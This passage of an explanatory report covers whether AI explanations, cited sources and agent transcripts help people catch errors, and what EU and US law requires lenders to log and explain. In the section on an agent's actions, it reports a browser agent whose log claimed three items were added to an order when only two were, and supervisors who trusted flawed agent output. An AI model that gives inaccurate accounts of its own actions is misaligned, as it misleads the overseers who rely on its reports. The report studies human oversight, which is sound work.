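| | Answer and chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
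| | Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

On the factual questions, explanations made people accept more of both the right and the wrong answers. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation cancelled most of the drop in wrong answers accepted. When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people guess incorrectly.

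People did accept fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half.

On the exam problems, the chain of thought helped people recognise right answers but barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support this more clearly for the one-sided argument. People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. The improvement was about seven wrong answers in 100, which could be due to chance because each group had only 25 people.

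People's opinion of an explanation was a poor guide to whether they had judged the answer correctly. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct.

Other recent results are similar. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, enough to raise 60% correct to roughly 63%, but did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

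Sources can reveal an error only if somebody reads them. Kim and colleagues' participants opened at least one link for about a quarter of the answers that included links. In a study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time, more than on any other system's. By contrast, in a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both available passages of evidence for every claim. These participants had more reason to look, because their task was to check the model's verdict, and less work to do, because each click showed them a passage of evidence.

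Citations may also reassure people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), an experiment with 303 people, found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy, although random citations had the opposite effect. The experiment did not measure whether people found errors.

### An agent's actions

An agent's transcript gives people more to check, but also more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people supervised the agent while it did several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed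 it, although the order contained only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying the agent's process was "reasonable".

For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For the Marsh Joinery payment, it might have listed the assumption that the firm owed the full total, which the clerk could have corrected immediately. People found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

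*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who supervised a programming agent. Some of the agent's programs failed visibly, while others ran but contained a hidden defect. People often missed the hidden defects and were highly confident in their judgement. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

### Does the explanation make checking cheaper?

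*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for these mixed results. It argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that verifying must take less effort than solving the problem afresh. For example, a highlighted path lets someone check the solution to a large maze without solving it themselves, and a quotation from a trusted encyclopedia saying that Einstein was born in Ulm lets them check an answer about his birthplace without looking it up.

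Highlighting the words behind a program's classification of a film review usually does not help people find more errors. Suppose a program classifies a review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible. The highlighted words make the classification seem plausible, and the reader has to read the whole review to find the error.

A reader who spots an invalid step might also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer, because a program can be right for the wrong reason. In tests on school mathematics, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that 31.6% of the models' correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning. Even a reader who suspected the answer was right would have to solve the problem to be sure.

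Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations in five of these tasks let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The evidence is weaker than it seems because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

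The maze experiments are a better test because the highlighted and written paths contained the same information, but only the one that was easier to check reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted. Kim and colleagues' results mostly fit this pattern, since sources gave people something to check an answer against, while an explanation alone usually did not.

The new display for the browser agent made checking faster, but people did not find noticeably more errors. Easier checking may therefore be necessary but not enough to help people find more errors, since they can finish sooner instead of looking harder.

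### Two explanations of the refused loan

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused the loan "because of high debt". She could check this only by repeating the assessment. If the lender instead writes "because register A reports payments of 700", she only has to compare that figure with her bank statement. Fok and Weld's theory therefore predicts that she is much more likely to find the error.

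It still would not let her verify the whole decision. If a maze path goes through a wall, the program has not justified its suggestion, but another path might lead to the same exit. Similarly, the refusal could still rest on register B's entry, so the applicant would also need to check that entry, the income figure and the limit.

The second explanation could even mislead a caseworker at the lender. The easiest way to check it is to open register A, which does list 700, and this would make the wrong refusal look better supported. An easy check reveals an error only if its evidence does not contain the same error, so the lender should ask for the applicant's bank statements before the caseworker confirms the refusal.

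### Different readers of the same record

In most of these experiments, a person receives a program's advice and makes the final decision, much like a caseworker. Fok and Weld list experiments on lending, fraud detection and the treatment of sepsis, and in none of these did people with explanations do better than both people alone and the AI alone. But many of the participants in such experiments were recruited online and had neither a caseworker's training nor a caseworker's responsibility. Caseworkers also often judge risks, and although they can check what an applicant owes today, they can't check whether she will repay a loan over the next five years.

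None of the experiments described here asked participants to judge decisions about their own lives. The applicant has information that a caseworker lacks, and more reason to use it. The effect of the 50-cent bonus suggests that she would check more carefully than someone who judges quiz answers for a few dollars. But she may not know the lender's rules, and a fluent explanation could persuade her not to complain.

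An engineer who wants to repair the program needs an explanation that is faithful as well as easy to check, because relying on an invented argument would lead them to repair the wrong part. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important for a single decision, since even an invented argument can help if the reader can verify it. They expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and audits than for single decisions, though they did not test this. The studies of agents give some mostly discouraging evidence about technical users. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described checking agents' work by sampling parts of it and using rules of thumb rather than reviewing it in full.

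An investigator usually knows that something went wrong and has to find out where. This is a different task from deciding whether to accept an answer, so the experiments on accepting advice are weak evidence about how well people investigate errors. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Helen Rose traced the cancelled payment at Lepton to Horizon using detailed records. METR's researchers also had detailed records, and reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack despite mistakes by their AI analysts. These cases show that a record can lead an investigator to the cause of an error, but not how often it does, or how many investigators with the same record would have missed the cause.

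## What does the law require to be recorded and explained?

Lawmakers mostly treat the duty to keep records, which investigators need, as separate from the duty to explain decisions to the people affected. The main European duty to record is in the EU's AI Act. Duties to explain come from that act, European data protection law and American credit law.

### Automatic logs under the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. They must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, and to monitoring by the provider after release and by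 the deployer. If the lender bought its model from a software company, the company would be the provider and the lender would be the deployer.

Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months is short for tracing an error. A woman refused a loan in January might learn of false register entries only when she applied for a mortgage in September, and by then the lender could lawfully have deleted its logs.

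None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for credit assessment, employment and several other uses is 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product legislation, such as the rules on medical devices.

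Even then, the duties will probably not cover the lender's original program. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its introductory text excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would probably have excluded Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS for the same reason. It would cover the language model that replaced the lender's rule, although that model's reasons are much harder to record.

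### What counts as an event?

Article 12 does not define "event". Reading a register entry and issuing a refusal are clearly events, but a provider could argue that it need not record inferences, such as the ratio of 35%, because they are not events. A regulator could reply that nobody can trace how a credit system functions without a record of its inferences. The regulator's reading fits the article's purpose better, but the wording does not settle the question.

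appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends an "inference log" as one way to comply. The term can be confusing because, in machine learning, inference means running a trained model on new input. The log helps engineers identify the inputs that led to unwanted behaviour, but it need not contain the steps between input and output. The guide also recommends recording which version of the training data the developers used, so that engineers can trace a fault back to that data.

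Article 12 is much more specific about one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Systems that do this must be able to record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for lending, but a similar one might require a record of the registers consulted, the entries they returned and the name of any clerk who confirmed the decision.

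UN Regulation No. 157, on automated vehicles, lists in detail what must be recorded. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. The car must record each time the system is switched on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry has a date and time and, where appropriate, a reason, such as the driver unfastening the seat belt.

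A manufacturer can test compliance by triggering each event and checking for the entry. After a crash, an investigator can tell whether the driver or the system was in control, which is often the central legal question. However, these entries don't show why the system failed to brake for a lorry. The list works because the question investigators would ask was known in advance. An equally predictable question in lending is which figures the lender relied on.

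Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that Article 12 leaves open, but they were not ready in the summer of 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. The EU intends to recognise the European standard under the AI Act, so that companies that follow it can presume they comply with the requirements it covers.

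The finished standards may still let providers choose much of what they log. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft requires companies to use risk management to identify which events to log. One company might decide that a ratio of 35% is worth recording, and another that it is not. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international standard includes an information model, a common structure for log entries. That could help an investigator combine logs from different organisations, even if they record different events.

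Some researchers think logging the system alone is not enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that, when people and AI share high-risk work, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a failure to supervise. A log of inputs, outputs and tool calls may not show these problems. In the Marsh Joinery case, for example, a log could show the payment without showing whether the clerk had meant to authorise it. The argument is reasonable as a guide to good records, but it is less convincing as a reading of Article 12, which mentions the people involved only in its list for biometric systems.

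### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires explanations of some decisions. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading ruling on that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

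The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, it told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, so the score could not explain the refusal.

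An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not given CK enough information. The company added nothing, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by that court recommended that the company give her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

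The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the company's system did not excuse it from this duty. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. If the score sent to CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the company also had to explain the difference.

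The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A lender that uses a language model could not safely comply by forwarding the model's written reasoning, because it often leaves out something that influenced the answer. Replaying the decision with different figures would provide better evidence and also produce the kind of explanation the Court suggested.

However, CK could not easily tell whether such an explanation was faithful. The Austrian court had worried that a company could give false information that sounded plausible. The Court of Justice held that people can check the accuracy of their own data through the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1). But it did not give them a general right to the formula or to other people's scores, which the expert thought necessary for checking the calculation.

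A company also cannot withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. It must give disputed information, including any that contains other people's personal data, to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The procedure protects legitimate secrets, but an applicant may have to trust an authority that a calculation was correct.

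Credit agencies cannot avoid the duty by leaving the final decision to the lender. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

### Explanations when a person makes the decision

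Article 86 of the AI Act lets people request an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it will probably be used mainly for decisions that people make with the help of AI, rather than fully automated ones.

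It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date is unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. Law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

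### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give applicants the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell them that they can request those reasons. This applies however the lender assesses applicants, whether by a clerk's judgement or a neural network.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, explained in two circulars what reasons lenders must give. The 2022 circular stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The 2023 circular warned lenders against ticking a reason on the regulator's sample form if it was not the real one. According to HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders’ use of A.I*, lenders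 had to disclose the specific reasons even if applicants would be surprised or angry to learn which data had counted against them.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation, according to NCLC (2025), but lenders no longer have an official statement of how the regulator would apply the law to complex models.

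The regulator may have replaced the 2022 circular. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, that makes the same points. But the earlier one, Circular 2022-03, also came out in May, so Liput may have confused the two. A lender should confirm that the new circular exists before relying on it.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to give reasons among the core changes. However, the new rule removes liability for neutral policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. Statistics that show unequal results will therefore be weaker evidence against lenders under this regulation, and applicants will depend more on the reasons for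 individual refusals.

### Would the applicant find the false figure?

The table shows how each rule would apply to the refused loan if the lender used an AI system that the rule covers and, for the American rules, if the registers were credit reporting agencies.

| Rule | What the applicant could obtain | Would she learn that register A's figure was wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logging duties | Nothing directly, though authorities can request the logs | No |
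| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Perhaps, if the lender includes the figure of 700 |
| GDPR, right to an explanation | How the lender used her income and debt payments | She might notice a problem if told that payments of 600 or less would have been accepted |
| GDPR, general right of access | Her data, and any available information about their source | Yes, if she compares 700 with her bank statements |
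| US duty to give reasons | A reason such as "excessive obligations in relation to income" | Probably not from the reason alone |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The name of the register and a free copy of its report | Yes, if she requests the report and checks it |

The two most useful rights give her the data, and both apply whether or not the lender used AI. The American reason in the table could describe the lender's decision specifically and accurately without revealing the error.

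She would also have to check register B's entry. Once she proves the error, the GDPR lets her demand a correction from each register. A register that corrects its entry must normally notify everyone it disclosed the data to.

### Keeping the evidence and deleting the data

A record detailed enough to explain a refusal contains a lot of personal information. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. People can also ask for their data to be erased. A lender that keeps records of every applicant's income and debts for years, in case one applicant complains, exposes all the applicants to a possible leak.

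The law resolves part of this conflict by letting a lender refuse to erase data that another law requires it to keep, or that it needs for legal claims. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, the six-month minimum will usually override a request for erasure. After that, the lender needs another justification for keeping the data. The time limit for a legal challenge would be a sensible guide, since the data could matter as evidence until then. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information used to assess it and the statement of reasons for 25 months.

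Erasure can also harm the person who requests it. If the applicant has the lender delete her file soon after the refusal, she may destroy the proof that the lender relied on a false figure. She can instead request restriction while the lender checks a disputed figure, or if she needs the data for a legal claim. Restriction means that the lender keeps the data but mostly stops using them.

Correcting the data raises a similar problem, because the record of the refusal must still show the figure the lender used. The lender should use 500 in future decisions but keep a note that register A reported 700 on the date of the refusal. The note is accurate because it records what the register reported.

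Good records can also help a lender decide what data to delete. If the justification records show that no decision used applicants' postcodes, the lender has little reason to keep the postcodes. If the lender uses a neural network, it is much harder to establish that postcodes had no effect, so the lender has a stronger reason to keep them as evidence.

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the expert wanted other people's scores to check CK's result. If those people had successfully requested erasure, part of the evidence would have been lost. The Court's solution was to give protected information to an authority, which can limit who sees the data but works only if someone has kept them.

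### Storing fingerprints instead of the data

One proposed compromise is to delete the data and keep only their fingerprints, the short codes used in hash chains. If register A later produces an entry of 700 and its fingerprint matches the one the lender kept, an auditor can be confident that the lender used the same entry. If the lender built its hash chain from the entries' fingerprints instead of their text, it could also delete the text of one entry without breaking the chain.

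An auditor cannot explain anything from a fingerprint alone. If register A has overwritten its old entry and nobody else has a copy, the auditor has no text to compare with the fingerprint. Even a match shows only that the entry is unchanged, and the entry could still be false.

A fingerprint also doesn't always hide the data. Suppose somebody knows the applicant's number and the register's name, and knows that the rest of the entry is a whole-number payment between 0 and 10,000. There are only 10,001 possible entries, and an ordinary computer can calculate all their fingerprints in a fraction of a second. An auditor could recover the missing figure of 700 this way, but so could somebody who had stolen the fingerprints. A fingerprint may count as personal data as long as someone can link it to the applicant.

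The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint. A number made of 128 random binary digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so guessing is impractical for anyone who does not have it. If the lender destroys the random number along with the entry, the fingerprint reveals practically nothing, but it is also useless as evidence.

The lender could instead give the applicant the entry and its random number, then keep only the fingerprint. She could later prove which figure the lender had used, and a thief who broke into the lender's files could not recover that figure. But the lender could no longer explain the refusal without her help, and if she lost her copy, neither could show which figure had come from the register. This arrangement would not replace the logs the AI Act will require, or the records an American lender must keep for 25 months.
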